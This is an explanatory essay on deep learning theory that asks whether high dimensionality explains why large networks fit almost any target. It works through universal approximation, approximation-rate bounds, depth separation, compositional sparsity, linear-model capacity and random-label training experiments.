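# Why high-dimensional learning systems can fit almost any target, and whether high dimensionality alone explains it

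## What the claim says, and four meanings of dimension

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. In deep learning, the network passes each input through many layers of simple operations, and a computer sets the parameters from examples. Much the same procedure has produced systems that recognise speech, caption photographs and translate between languages. A large enough network can usually reproduce even labels assigned at random.

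One popular geometric explanation for this versatility is that training can move a network with billions of parameters in billions of directions, so a good setting of the parameters always exists and some path of decreasing loss always leads to it. Whether this is correct depends on what the explanation has to explain and on which of several quantities "dimension" refers to.

### A network that tells sevens from ones

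A network that tells a handwritten 7 from a handwritten 1 can serve as an example. Its input is a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels, or 784 numbers. Each of its 100 hidden units multiplies every pixel value by a separate weight, adds up the products and an offset, and outputs the result, or zero if the result is negative. The network then computes a single score by adding a weighted sum of these 100 outputs to a final offset. The target score is 1 for a 7 and 0 for a 1, and any score above 0.5 counts as a 7. The network has 78,601 parameters, made up of 78,400 weights on the pixels, 100 hidden-unit offsets, 100 weights on the hidden units' outputs and the final offset.

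Suppose people have labelled 1,000 such images. These labelled images are the training data. In the narrow sense, the target is this data, which the network has to reproduce, and in the wider sense it is the rule that determines which digit an image shows.

The loss is a single number for how badly the network is doing, here the average squared gap between score and label over the 1,000 images. The gradient is a list of 78,601 slopes, one for each parameter, and each slope is the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter alone moved. Gradient descent starts from random parameters and repeats one step:

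θ(new) = θ(old) − η · ∇L(θ(old))

where θ is the full list of parameters, ∇L is the gradient of the loss and η is a small step size. If the slope for some weight is 2 and η is 0.01, that weight goes down by 0.02. All the others move in the same step, and the computer repeats this thousands of times. (In practice it usually estimates the gradient from a small batch of examples at each step, which is stochastic gradient descent.) If one pictures the loss as the height of a surface over all possible parameter settings, the loss landscape, then training is a walk downhill on it.

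Once the loss is near zero, the network fits the training data. That alone is weak evidence that it can recognize a new image of a 7, since a network that had only stored the 1,000 images would fit them just as well. Engineers therefore keep some labelled images out of training as test data and measure the network's accuracy on those.

Every deep learning system, however big, has an architecture, data, a task and a learning rule. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) list these parts in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* and point out that none of them is hidden, since a researcher can record every weight and every gradient. They see complexity as the obstacle to a theory.

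### The claim in its proponents' words

The best-known version of the claim is a remark that Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, remembers hearing from Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI: "The models, they just want to learn." Amodei told the story to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in 2023, in *Dario Amodei (Anthropic CEO)*. Before he met Sutskever, he had been building speech recognition systems at Baidu, adding layers and training for longer, and had seen very consistent patterns that he thought were peculiar to speech. After hearing the remark, he concluded that the patterns were general.

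"Want" is a figure of speech. Literally, the claim is that the loss goes down reliably on very different problems if the engineers avoid foolish mistakes. Amodei attached conditions of roughly that kind: good data, enough room for the model to operate in, and no bad numerical conditioning. He put the claim more strongly when he retold the story to Lex Fridman in *Transcript for Dario Amodei*, saying that models want to solve the problem "regardless of what the problem is". The remark describes a regularity but doesn't explain it. When Patel asked why adding computing power and data works so well, Amodei answered that nobody yet knows and that it is almost entirely an empirical fact.

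Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, went further in *The Intelligence Age* (2024), writing that "humanity discovered an algorithm that could really, truly learn any distribution of data". A distribution here is a source of examples, together with how often each kind of example turns up. VentureBeat's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman anticipates superintelligence soon* reproduced the full sentence, which includes a parenthesis where Altman corrects himself and says that the algorithm learns the underlying "rules" that produce the data. The correction matters because recovering the rule behind a table of sevens and ones is a much bigger achievement than reproducing the table.

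People take such statements seriously in 2026 partly because the forecasts that went with them have held up. When Patel interviewed Amodei again, three years after their first conversation, Amodei said the technology had advanced about as he expected, give or take a year or two. But neither a forecaster's record nor a high score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test problems) can prove a claim about *any* target. People choose benchmark problems because they find them interesting, so those problems are an unrepresentative sample of all possible input-output rules.

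### The geometric explanation

Ryan Moulton's October 2020 essay, *Why Deep Learning Works Even Though It Shouldn't*, is a good source for the popular form of the explanation. Moulton says that he is not an expert and that parts of the essay may be wrong, though he thinks it is more likely to be incomplete. The essay opens with two arguments.

One is about where training starts. The squared distance between two parameter settings is a sum with one term per parameter, and sums of very many random terms cluster tightly around their average. So in a space with very many dimensions, randomly drawn points all lie at about the same distance from one another. Moulton infers that there are no bad places to start, and that good parameters are always a short jump away. The first inference is fair, given his stated assumption that good settings are plentiful and look statistically like random starting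 points. The second doesn't follow, because equal distances need not be short. Two independent random settings, with parameters scattered around zero, lie about 1.4 times as far from each other as either lies from the origin. The argument also depends heavily on the assumption that good settings are plentiful, which nothing about distances supports.

Moulton also argues that high dimensionality helps keep training from getting stuck. Training stalls at a critical point, a setting where every slope is zero, but this is a true trap only if it is a local minimum, with the loss rising in all directions around it like walls. "In 4 dimensions, you can walk through walls," he writes, and GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, has 175 billion. With so many directions, he reasons, at least one should lead down. *LDL 2*, a blog post on the same question, calculates that if each of 10,000 directions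 is as likely to go up as down, the chance that all of them go up is about 1 in 10³⁰⁰⁰. The post adds that this calculation assumes the directions are independent, and that usually they aren't.

The academic version is more careful. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of deep learning in artificial intelligence*, Sejnowski (2020) describes the networks of the 1980s, which rarely had more than one hidden layer but already had orders of magnitude more parameters than traditional statistical models. According to the theory of the time, they should have got stuck in poor minima during training and performed badly on new data. Instead, training rarely got stuck, and the loss fell sharply after long plateaus. Sejnowski gives two reasons for this. Most critical points in a high-dimensional parameter space are saddle points, from which the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. Networks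 with so many parameters also have a great many settings that work, so training searches through "a haystack of needles". His list of open questions begins with how networks with so many parameters can generalise from so few examples.

### Three claims inside one

"Large networks can learn anything" contains three claims, and the sevens-and-ones network can satisfy one of them and fail the next.

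*Expressivity* concerns whether any setting of the 78,601 parameters gives the right score on all 1,000 images. If the network had one hidden unit instead of a hundred, there might well be no such setting, and then no training method could help.

*Trainability* is whether gradient descent, from an ordinary random start, can find a setting that fits the target in a practical amount of time, assuming such a setting exists. A setting can exist mathematically and still be out of reach in practice.

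*Generalisation* is accuracy on new images from the same source. Suppose we replace the true labels of the 1,000 images with coin tosses and train on the results. A flexible enough network will fit the coin tosses. But on new images with new coin tosses, it will be right half the time on average, as will every other method, because the labels are unrelated to the images.

Theorists have long treated representation, generalisation and optimisation as separate questions. According to Simon and colleagues, machine learning researchers first asked which functions a simple model can represent; once they came to see learning as a statistical problem, they asked when learning from a finite sample generalises, and a theory of optimisation developed alongside. Neural networks generalise and train better than the classical theories can guarantee. *Loss landscapes and understanding deep learning* (2023),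 an openly speculative essay, also distinguishes two fundamental questions, why models are trainable and why they generalise, and tries to answer both through the geometry of the loss landscape.

Many proponents of the geometric explanation assert only the first two claims. *LDL 2* concludes only that local optima aren't really a problem for deep learning. Moulton's two arguments are also about reaching good parameters, although he states the broader aim of explaining why bigger and deeper models always get better, even on the same data or less. Altman's sentence needs all three claims because it uses the word "rules". Sutskever's "learn" could refer to the first two claims or to all three. His later views suggest that he does not regard generalisation as settled. His November 2025 interview with Patel has a chapter headed "Why humans generalize better than models".

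Showing that a network can fit nonsense therefore does not weaken *LDL 2*, and showing that gradient descent never gets stuck gives Altman's position very little support.

### What "dimension" counts

The word has at least four uses in these discussions. For the sevens-and-ones network they come out as follows.

| Quantity | What it measures | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Parameter dimension (p) | Adjustable numbers in the network | 78,601 |
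| Input dimension (d) | Coordinates in one input | 784 |
| Surplus parameters | Parameters relative to the constraints that the n training examples impose | 78,601 against 1,000, or about 79 to 1 |
| Intrinsic dimension | Fewest directions in parameter space within which training still reaches a stated performance | Not computable from the design; someone has to measure it |

These quantities can change independently. Increasing the number of hidden units from 100 to 1,000 raises p to 786,001 but leaves d at 784. If the network instead keeps its 100 hidden units and is trained on 100,000 labelled images, there are more constraints than parameters, so the surplus disappears even though p and d have not changed. A network with a billion parameters and ten billion examples would have a very large parameter dimension but no surplus by this count.

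Statisticians object to models with more parameters than data points. In *Deep networks are not too complex*, Banburski (2020) notes that textbooks advise fitting ten data points with a line, which has two parameters, whereas deep learning is more like fitting them with a polynomial of a thousand coefficients. *How To Think About Overparameterized Models* explains that such models have enough parameters for training to converge to zero training error, matching every training point exactly.

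A network's intrinsic dimension on a task is the smallest number of random directions in parameter space that training needs to reach a chosen accuracy. For example, we might let training move the parameters only along combinations of 500 (an invented number) random directions in the 78,601-dimensional space. If the network still reaches 95% accuracy, but doesn't with fewer directions, its intrinsic dimension at the 95% standard is 500. This number depends on the task as well as the network, so a harder target could need more directions in the same network.

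Unlike the other kinds of dimension in the popular story, a large input dimension d normally makes learning harder, because the number of examples needed to cover the input space grows exponentially with d (the "curse of dimensionality"). So "high-dimensional" can describe either what supposedly makes learning succeed or what makes it difficult. Sejnowski uses the term both ways within a few pages, once for the parameter space that training moves through and once for the real world, which he thinks may have no low-dimensional model. His two reasons why training succeeds also depend on different quantities. The argument about saddle points depends on the number of parameters p being large, while the "haystack of needles" argument depends on having surplus parameters.

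### The argument in steps

Put together from these sources, the full argument runs:

1. With enough parameters, some setting of the network fits the target.
2. When parameters are in surplus, fitting settings are abundant, and a random start is never badly placed.
3. When p is very large, almost every critical point with a high loss is a saddle, because a minimum needs the loss to rise in every direction at once.
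4. Gradient descent therefore always finds a way down, and reaches a fitting setting in feasible time.
5. The setting that it reaches is also right on new inputs.

Conclusion: a large enough network learns any target, and it does so because its parameter space has so many dimensions.

The claim that big networks can fit any training set, by itself, depends only on premises 1 to 4. Premise 4 does not follow from premise 3 alone, because a landscape without traps may still have plateaus that take impractically long to cross, or slopes along which the loss keeps falling towards a value well above zero.

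Dimension does not appear in premise 5, and the coin-toss labels show why that is a problem. The network trained on true labels and the one trained on random labels have the same p, d and surplus, but only the first can learn to read new digits. Of the four quantities, only the intrinsic dimension could differ between them, because only it depends on the target.

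## Which functions a network can represent, and at what size

The geometric argument assumes that, with enough parameters, some setting of the network fits the target. In 1989, several groups of mathematicians proved a version of this, called the universal approximation theorem, for targets that are rules rather than finite tables. The theorem does not establish how many parameters are enough, which depends heavily on the number of inputs.

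### The universal approximation theorem

A network with one hidden layer of m units computes

F(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x + bₘ)

where x is the list of d inputs, wⱼ and bⱼ are the input weights and offset of unit j, and aⱼ is the weight on its output. The function σ is the activation function. In the sevens-and-ones network it is the rule that turns negative results into zero, which makes each hidden unit a rectified linear unit, or ReLU.

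Suppose f is a continuous function on a compact region of d-dimensional space (one that is closed and bounded, such as a cube with its faces), and the activation function is continuous and not a polynomial. Then for every error ε > 0, there is a number of units m and a choice of weights and offsets for which F(x) is within ε of f(x) at every point of the region. Mukherjee and Talukdar (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Neural Networks*, credit this form of the theorem to Leshno and colleagues, who showed in 1993 that it holds for a continuous activation function exactly when that function is not a polynomial. Cybenko's 1989 proof covered only S-shaped activation functions.

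Simple examples show why the conditions are needed. If σ were squaring, adding units would only add more squares, so the network could never compute anything beyond a quadratic. The region has to be bounded because a ReLU network with one input eventually becomes a straight line in each direction, so it can't follow a sine wave forever. The target has to be continuous because a network that computes a continuous function can't reproduce a sudden jump exactly. This restriction rarely matters in practice. The labels of the sevens and ones jump from 0 to 1, but a continuous score that climbs steeply somewhere between the two kinds of image can still separate them.

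The chapter *A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, from the online book Neural Networks and Deep Learning, builds by hand a network that approximates a function f of one input between 0 and 1. An S-shaped unit with a very large input weight, say 1,000, is practically a switch that outputs 0 to the left of some point and 1 to the right, with the point set by the unit's offset. Two such units with output weights h and −h make a bump, which has height h between their switching points and zero elsewhere. The construction divides the interval from 0 to 1 into N short pieces and puts a bump over each, with its height set to the value of f there. The bumps add up to a staircase that follows f, so the network is in effect a lookup table.

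If the slope of f is never steeper than C, then f changes by at most C/N within each of the N pieces, so C/ε pieces are enough for error ε. Mukherjee and Talukdar give a version that uses one switch per piece instead of two, so ten units are enough for a slope of at most 1 and an error of 0.1.

With two inputs, each bump must cover a small square, and with d inputs, a small d-dimensional cube. Yarotsky (2018), in *Optimal approximation of continuous functions by very deep ReLU networks*, places spikes on a grid in the same way. If neighbouring grid points are 1/N apart, there are about Nᵈ of them, and each needs its own block of units. With ten points per side, a network needs a hundred blocks for two inputs and a thousand for three.

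Polynomials are also universal approximators. Weierstrass proved in 1885 that they can approximate any continuous function on a closed interval as closely as one likes, and the same holds for polynomials in d variables on any compact region. One of the 1989 proofs for neural networks relies on the Stone–Weierstrass theorem, a generalisation of his result. So universality cannot explain why engineers build speech recognisers from networks rather than polynomials.

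### What an arbitrary target costs

The bump construction might simply be wasteful. In 1989 DeVore, Howard and Micchelli proved that, under one assumption, no construction can do fundamentally better. Their bound involves the smoothness r of the target, which is roughly the number of derivatives that it has and that stay below a fixed size. At r = 1, only the slope is under control. Yarotsky (2016), in *Error bounds for approximations with deep ReLU networks*, applies their theorem to networks. If one architecture can approximate every function of smoothness r on the d-dimensional unit cube to within ε, the number of its weights W satisfies

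W ≥ c · ε^(−d/r)

for some constant c. The assumption is that the weights depend continuously on the target, so that a slight change in the target changes the weights only slightly. In the table, ε is 0.1 and r is 1. The last column gives the corresponding bound for ReLU networks without the continuity assumption.

| Inputs (d) | Weights needed if they depend continuously on the target | Weights needed by ReLU networks otherwise |
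|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | about 3 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100,000 |
| 784 | 10⁷⁸⁴ | 10³⁹² |

These figures leave out the constants, so they are rates of growth rather than exact counts. On the same rough scale, GPT-3's 175 billion parameters would be enough for about eleven inputs, and the sevens-and-ones network's 78,601 parameters would be enough for fewer than five. Smoother targets need smaller networks, since doubling r halves the exponent, but r would have to be about 78 to reduce the 784-pixel figure to 10 billion.

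The curse of dimensionality thus applies to weights as well as to training examples. Yarotsky's 2016 proof shows why by dividing the cube into Nᵈ cells, in each of which the target function may or may not have a small bump. All the resulting functions are equally smooth, and whether one cell has a bump doesn't indicate whether its neighbours do. A network that can approximate all these functions must be able to reproduce every possible pattern of bumps. With 784 inputs, even two cells per side make 2⁷⁸⁴ cells, or about 10²³⁶.

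The continuity assumption matters because the best choice of weights is in general a discontinuous function of the target, even for networks with one hidden layer. Yarotsky proved in the same 2016 paper that, without this assumption, ReLU networks still need at least about ε^(−d/2r) weights. His 2018 paper showed that very deep networks achieve this halved exponent at r = 1, and *The phase diagram of approximation rates for deep neural networks* (Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk, 2019) extended the result to every degree of smoothness.

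The construction packs information about many cells into the binary digits of a single weight, and a long chain of layers reads the digits out one after another. For ten inputs, an error of 0.1 and r = 1, this takes about 100,000 weights with about 100,000 binary digits each, whereas computers typically store a weight in 16 or 32. The total is again about 10 billion, because by an old theorem of Kolmogorov, describing an arbitrary function of smoothness r to within ε takes on the order of ε^(−d/r) bits, wherever they are stored.

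Yarotsky and Zhevnerchuk encode all the information about the target in a single, extremely precise weight, using a network that also has periodic activation functions, such as sine waves. They call this result purely theoretical, and they suspect that networks whose weights change discontinuously with the target would be hard to train by the usual gradient-based methods. So dropping the continuity assumption reduces the number of weights, but mostly by requiring more precision in those that remain.

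For an arbitrary target, a high input dimension makes representation harder, and adding parameters is not a practical way to compensate. At ε = 0.1 and r = 1, each additional input multiplies the number of parameters required by ten, or by about three if the weights can be arbitrarily precise. Yet small networks can tell sevens from ones in images of 784 pixels. The function that separates these digits must be very unusual among functions of 784 variables, and it is useful to ask what makes it unusual.

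### Targets with few waves

Barron gave one answer in 1993. He measured functions by their Fourier transform, the recipe for building a function out of waves, instead of by their derivatives. For each wave in the recipe, multiply its amplitude by its frequency, and add up the results:

C = ∫ |ω| · |f̂(ω)| dω

Here ω is the frequency of a wave, with one component for each input, and f̂(ω) is its amplitude. Barron's class is the set of functions with finite C. Within any ball, a network with one hidden layer of m units can approximate such a function with a root-mean-square error of at most a constant times C/√m.

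The exponent no longer depends on the number of inputs. If C and the other constant are both 1, a hundred units guarantee an error of at most 0.1, whether there are ten inputs or 784. This guarantee covers the average error over the ball, so it is weaker than one for every point. Mukherjee and Talukdar report that Makovoz later improved the rate to m^(−1/2−1/(2d)) and proved that no better rate exists. With 784 inputs, the improvement is very small.

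But C itself may depend on d. The dependence is mild for the bell-shaped function exp(−|x|²/2), where C is at most √d. That is 28 for 784 inputs, and the hundred units become 78,400. C can be far larger for other functions. The wave sin t + ⅓ sin 3t never rises above 0.95, although its two amplitudes add up to 1.33. Multiplying 784 copies of it, one for each pixel, and scaling the product to peak at 1 gives a function whose amplitudes add up to 2³⁹², or about 10¹¹⁸, and whose C is larger still. Barron's guarantee is useless for this function, even though C is finite. His theorem therefore identifies a family of targets that need few units, but one has to find out how large C is to learn whether a particular high-dimensional target is among them.

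### Targets that reuse their own steps

Barron's result needs only one hidden layer. Some targets are cheap for deep networks and very expensive for shallow ones, and a sawtooth is the standard example. Take the function m(x) that equals 2x when x is below ½ and 2(1 − x) from there on. Its graph between 0 and 1 is a single tooth, going up from 0 to 1 and back down again. Three ReLU units are enough to compute it:

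m(x) = 2·ReLU(x) − 4·ReLU(x − ½) + 2·ReLU(x − 1)

Applying m repeatedly takes an input of 0.1 to 0.2, then 0.4, then 0.8, then 0.4 again. As x goes from 0 to 1, m(x) rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0, so m(m(x)) traces the full shape of m twice and has two teeth. Each further application doubles the number of teeth, so k applications give 2^(k−1) teeth, made of 2ᵏ straight pieces.

Adding a layer can multiply the number of straight pieces in the graph. A network with ten hidden layers of three units each can carry out ten repetitions, so its 30 units produce 1,024 pieces. In a network with a single hidden layer, each ReLU unit adds at most one bend, so the same sawtooth takes 1,023 units. For twenty repetitions, the deep network needs 60 units and the single-layer network needs more than a million.

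Telgarsky (2016), in *Benefits of depth in neural networks*, turned this into a theorem about approximation. For every whole number k, he constructed a function that a ReLU network computes with 2k³ + 8 layers and 3k³ + 12 units. Any ReLU network with at most k layers and at most 2ᵏ units differs from this function by at least 1/64 on average. The proof counts how often each network's output crosses the level ½. If one function crosses it many times and another only a few, the two lie on opposite sides of ½ on about half of the stretches between crossings. Depth reduces the number of units only when k is fairly large. At k = 10, the deep network has 3,012 units, more than the shallow networks' limit of 1,024. At k = 20, it has 24,012 units, while the shallow networks' limit is more than a million. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) presents a version in which the deep network's layers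 and units grow in proportion to k² instead of k³.

This exponential gap exists even with a single input, so it doesn't come from the input dimension. Eldan and Shamir proved a related result in which the input dimension does matter. A network with two hidden layers can represent certain functions of d inputs with a number of units polynomial in d, while a network with one hidden layer needs exponentially many to represent the same functions.

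In a 2016 paper, Yarotsky approximates x² by subtracting sawtooth functions from x, with weights of ¼, 1/16, 1/64 and so on. Four sawtooth functions bring the error below 0.001, and each additional one divides it by four. Multiplication follows from squaring, because xy = ½((x + y)² − x² − y²). A deep ReLU network can therefore do ordinary arithmetic very accurately with few units.

### Targets that a computer can calculate quickly

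Networks can also compute logic gates with few units. If a and b are each 0 or 1, then AND is ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 if both inputs are 1 and 0 otherwise. NOT is 1 − a, and OR is a + b − ReLU(a + b − 1). Exclusive or, which is 1 if exactly one input is 1, is ReLU(a + b) − 2·ReLU(a + b − 1). Replacing every gate of a Boolean circuit in this way turns the circuit into a network, with a few units per gate and some more to carry values from layer to layer.

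Take parity, for instance, which asks whether the number of black pixels in a black-and-white image is odd. For 784 pixels this takes 783 exclusive ors, or roughly 1,600 ReLU units. (Whether gradient descent would ever find those weights is another matter.)

Circuits can in turn imitate computer programs. *Position* (Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard result from complexity theory that a computation of T steps can be converted into a circuit with on the order of T·log T gates. So if a program can compute a function in a number of steps that grows only polynomially with the size of the input, a network whose size also grows polynomially, rather than exponentially, can represent it.

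Networks of practical size can represent only a tiny minority of functions. There are 2⁷⁸⁴ possible black-and-white images of 784 pixels, and a yes-or-no rule can assign either answer to each image independently. A network needs at least 2⁷⁸⁴ bits in its weights to have a different setting for each such rule.

### Compositional sparsity

Tomaso Poggio and his collaborators have argued for about a decade that networks of manageable size can represent practical targets because those targets are compositionally sparse. Danhofer, Poggio and colleagues call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of simple functions, each of which takes at most a small, fixed number of inputs, and the number of these simple functions grows at most polynomially with d.

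Consider a function of eight inputs that consists of two-input pieces, arranged like the matches of a knockout tournament:

f = h₇( h₅( h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄) ), h₆( h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈) ) )

If we again ignore constants and assume that the weights depend continuously on the target, a network needs about 10⁸ parameters to approximate an arbitrary function of eight inputs with r = 1 and an error of 0.1. A deep network that has the same structure as the tournament only has to approximate seven functions of two inputs, each with about 10² parameters, so it needs about 700 parameters in total.

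This is slightly too optimistic, because errors made in the early rounds pass through the later ones. If no piece amplifies the errors it receives, the errors of the three rounds at worst add up, so each piece must be accurate to 1/30. Each piece then needs about 900 parameters and the whole network about 6,300, which is still about 16,000 times fewer than a hundred million. For 784 inputs, the tournament has 783 pieces in ten rounds. Each piece must be accurate to 1/100 and needs about 10,000 parameters, so the total is about 8 million, compared with 10⁷⁸⁴.

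The deep network needs fewer parameters because the exponent now depends on the two inputs of a single piece instead of all the inputs of the whole function. Danhofer and colleagues state the general theorem, which Poggio and others published in 2017, as follows. A shallow network needs on the order of ε^(−d) parameters, and a deep one needs on the order of d·ε^(−2). The theorem applies only to a deep network whose connections follow the structure of the target, so someone has to know that structure or find it through training.

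In image recognition, engineers supply part of it by designing convolutional networks so that each unit takes input only from a small patch of the layer below. Danhofer and colleagues think such networks suit images because of this restriction, and not because of the better-known fact that they treat every position in the image alike.

Other kinds of structure would also lower the exponent. Natural images may lie on or near a low-dimensional curved surface in the space of all possible images. Or the target may depend on only a few weighted sums of the inputs, so that the number of sums replaces d. Danhofer and colleagues discuss both ideas as rivals to their theory. They doubt that real data are as well behaved as the first requires, and note that most theorems about the second concern very shallow networks and simplified training methods. More than one of these explanations could be true.

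### Is the property too common to explain learning?

Danhofer and colleagues prove that every function a computer can calculate efficiently is compositionally sparse. Their proof turns the program into a circuit and splits any gate with many inputs into gates with two, so that the gates are the pieces. They take this as a sign that their theory applies widely. But a neural network of practical size is itself an efficient program, so any rule it reproduces must be compositionally sparse. Compositional sparsity therefore cannot explain why training succeeds on some efficiently computable targets and fails on others, since all of them have it.

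It does fail on some if one-way functions exist, which is a standard assumption in cryptography. These are functions that are easy to calculate but practically impossible to reverse. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali used this assumption in 1986 to construct functions that small circuits can compute but whose outputs no efficient algorithm can tell from random ones. No efficient learning method can work out such a function from examples of its inputs and outputs, even though all of these functions are compositionally sparse.

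Danhofer and colleagues accept this, and hold that sparsity is necessary for efficient representation but not sufficient for efficient learning. They reply that the hardness result concerns the worst case, and that many natural subclasses are learnable, such as staircase functions, in which complicated terms build on simpler ones that the network can learn first. Learning is also easier when there are training examples for each piece of the target as well as for the whole, because the network then only has to learn a number of small functions. They suggest that ordinary text contains many such intermediate results, and conjecture that language models benefit in the same way from writing out their reasoning step by step.

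This defence is reasonable, but it changes the theory. In the paper's abstract, deep networks succeed because they can exploit sparse structure. After the concession, sparsity explains only why a network of practical size can represent the target. That still matters, since almost all functions of 784 inputs would need impractically large networks. Explaining learning requires additional conditions, such as staircases, worked steps and a suitable architecture, and nobody yet has a general account of which ones are enough. Some researchers suspect that training favours compact programs, which would be a further claim about which function training finds among those that fit the data.

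Some evidence suggests that training can find part of the structure unaided. Danhofer and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which stochastic gradient descent identified, in a network's first layer, the inputs on which the target depends. They list as an open question whether it can also find the right pieces in the deeper layers.

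## Why enough parameters can memorise any finite data set

Fitting an arbitrary rule on 784 inputs is infeasible because the rule assigns an output to every possible image. To fit a training set, a network only has to give the right outputs for n images, and its outputs for all other images can be anything. The number of parameters only has to grow in proportion to n, whatever the labels are. This is the most firmly proved part of the geometric explanation.

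### One feature per example

The simplest case is a model that computes p fixed numbers, called features, from each input and scores the input by a weighted sum of them. Training sets only the p weights. With n examples, fitting the data means solving n equations in p unknowns:

Xw = y

A linear model fits every label exactly if its list of weights w satisfies the equations Xw = y, where row i of the table X holds the features of example i and y is the list of labels. If the n rows of X are linearly independent, meaning that no row is a weighted sum of the others, these equations have a solution for every possible y.

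This works because the rows are independent, so each has a part at right angles to all the others. Scaling that part gives weights that score 1 on that row's example and 0 on the rest. Multiplying each example's weights by its label and adding the results gives weights that fit the whole table. For two examples with features (1, 0) and (1, 1), the weights (1, −1) score 1 on the first and 0 on the second, and the weights (0, 1) do the reverse. The weights 5·(1, −1) − 3·(0, 1) = (5, −8) therefore give the labels 5 and −3.

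The rows can be independent only if p is at least n. So the 784 raw pixels are too few to give 1,000 images arbitrary scores, but a model can compute more features. Kernel methods, for instance, can use one feature per training example, each measuring how similar the input is to that example. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reports solving the resulting equations for MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, in under three minutes on a workstation.

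A neural network's hidden units can provide enough features. Zhang and colleagues proved that a ReLU network with one hidden layer and 2n + d weights can fit any labels on any n distinct inputs with d coordinates each. Their construction first takes a weighted sum of each input's coordinates, with weights chosen so that every example lands at a different point on a line. It then gives each example a hidden unit that outputs zero until just before that example's point. Each unit affects only its own example and those further right, so the output weights can be set from left to right, each fitting its own example without changing the network's output on earlier ones.

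Suppose three examples fall at 1, 2 and 3 and have the labels 1, 0 and 1, and the bends are at 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5. The output weights must then be 2, −6 and 10. The same construction would fit the 1,000 sevens and ones with their own labels or with any labels chosen by coin toss. It would need 1,000 hidden units, all sharing one set of pixel weights, and 2,784 weights in total.

### How many labellings a single unit can fit

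With fewer features than examples, a linear model can still fit some labellings. Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, counted how many. A linear threshold unit answers yes if the weighted sum of its D features is positive and no if it is negative. Suppose the n examples are in general position, which here means that any D of their feature vectors (or all of them, if there are fewer than D) are linearly independent. Then the number of yes-or-no labellings that the unit can reproduce is

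C(n, D) = 2 · [ (n−1 choose 0) + (n−1 choose 1) + … + (n−1 choose D−1) ]

where (a choose b) is the number of ways to pick b things out of a. Cover credited several earlier authors with proofs and traced the argument back to the geometer Schläfli.

*Lecture 7* (Shiu, 2021) presents the proof with pictures of weight space, where each point is one setting of the D weights. Each example adds a flat surface through the origin that separates the settings that output yes from those that output no. After n examples, the surfaces divide the space into C(n, D) regions, each corresponding to one labelling. The surface for the next example splits only the regions it passes through. It passes through C(n, D−1) regions, because it has D−1 dimensions and the older surfaces cut it into that many pieces. Each split adds one region, so C(n+1, D) = C(n, D) + C(n, D−1), and the formula follows.

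The four corners of a square, with coordinates of 1 or −1, can be labelled in 2⁴ = 16 ways. A unit that takes the two coordinates and a constant feature equal to 1 has D = 3, so the formula gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3) = 14 labellings that it can produce. A straight line can leave all four corners on one side (2 labellings), separate one corner from the other three (8), or separate two neighbouring corners from the other two (4).

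The two remaining labellings are exclusive or, which is yes exactly when the coordinates differ, and its negation. Both give opposite corners the same label. If the score is w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, the scores of opposite corners add up to 2w₀ on both diagonals. Either labelling would require this sum to be positive on one diagonal and negative on the other, which is impossible.

Adding the product x₁x₂ as a fourth feature raises D to 4. The formula then gives 2·(1 + 3 + 3 + 1) = 16, so the unit can fit every labelling. It can fit exclusive or with a weight of −1 on the product and 0 on everything else. In this example, raising the dimension makes an impossible fit easy, just as in the popular explanation.

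For larger n, dividing C(n, D) by 2ⁿ gives the chance that the unit can fit labels chosen by coin toss. This equals the chance that n−1 tosses of a fair coin come up heads at most D−1 times. It is 1 when n is at most D, and exactly one half at n = 2D. With many features, the chance falls abruptly around n = 2D. A unit with 1,000 weights can fit all but about one in a million labellings of 1,800 examples, but only about one in 100,000 labellings of 2,200 examples. Cover therefore put the capacity of such a unit at two random patterns per weight, which agreed with earlier experiments.

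A single unit that takes 784 pixels and a constant has 785 weights. If the 1,000 images were in general position, it could fit almost any coin-toss labels without a hidden layer, because 1,000 is well below 1,570, twice the number of weights. (Pixels that are blank in every image don't count, so the real limit would be lower.) With 10,000 images it would almost certainly fail. Memorisation depends on the number of features per example, so a large D doesn't help if n is much larger.

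### Training on random labels

These theorems show that weights that fit the data exist. In 2016, Zhang and colleagues tested whether ordinary training would find such weights in networks that engineers used at the time. They took CIFAR-10, a set of 50,000 training images and 10,000 test images in ten classes such as cats and trucks, and replaced every label with a random one. They trained small versions of two convolutional networks, Inception and AlexNet, and two plain networks with hidden layers of 512 units. They switched off regularisation, which includes methods such as weight decay (a penalty on large weights) that discourage a network from fitting its data too closely.

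| Network | Parameters | True labels: training / test accuracy | Random labels: training / test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% / 85.75% | 100% / 9.78% |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% / 76.07% | 99.82% / 9.86% |
| Three hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 100% / 52.39% | 100% / 10.48% |
| One hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 100% / 50.51% | 99.34% / 10.61% |

All four networks fitted the random labels almost perfectly and did no better than guessing on the test images. Zhang and colleagues used the same step sizes and other training settings as for the true labels. On random labels the loss took longer to start falling, but then fell quickly. They put the total slowdown at "a small constant factor".

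They also shuffled the pixels of each image in a different random order and, in a separate experiment, replaced the pixels with random noise. The small Inception network still fitted the training set both times, and its loss started to fall sooner than it had with real images and random labels. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because noise images lie further apart than natural images of the same class, so it is easier to give them different labels.

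On ImageNet, which has about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a full-sized Inception network trained on random labels reached 95.20% accuracy on the training images and 0.11% on the test images. With weight decay and dropout (randomly switching off units during training), it still reached 91.18% training accuracy. The one failure was the small AlexNet, which did not converge on random CIFAR-10 labels when trained with weight decay.

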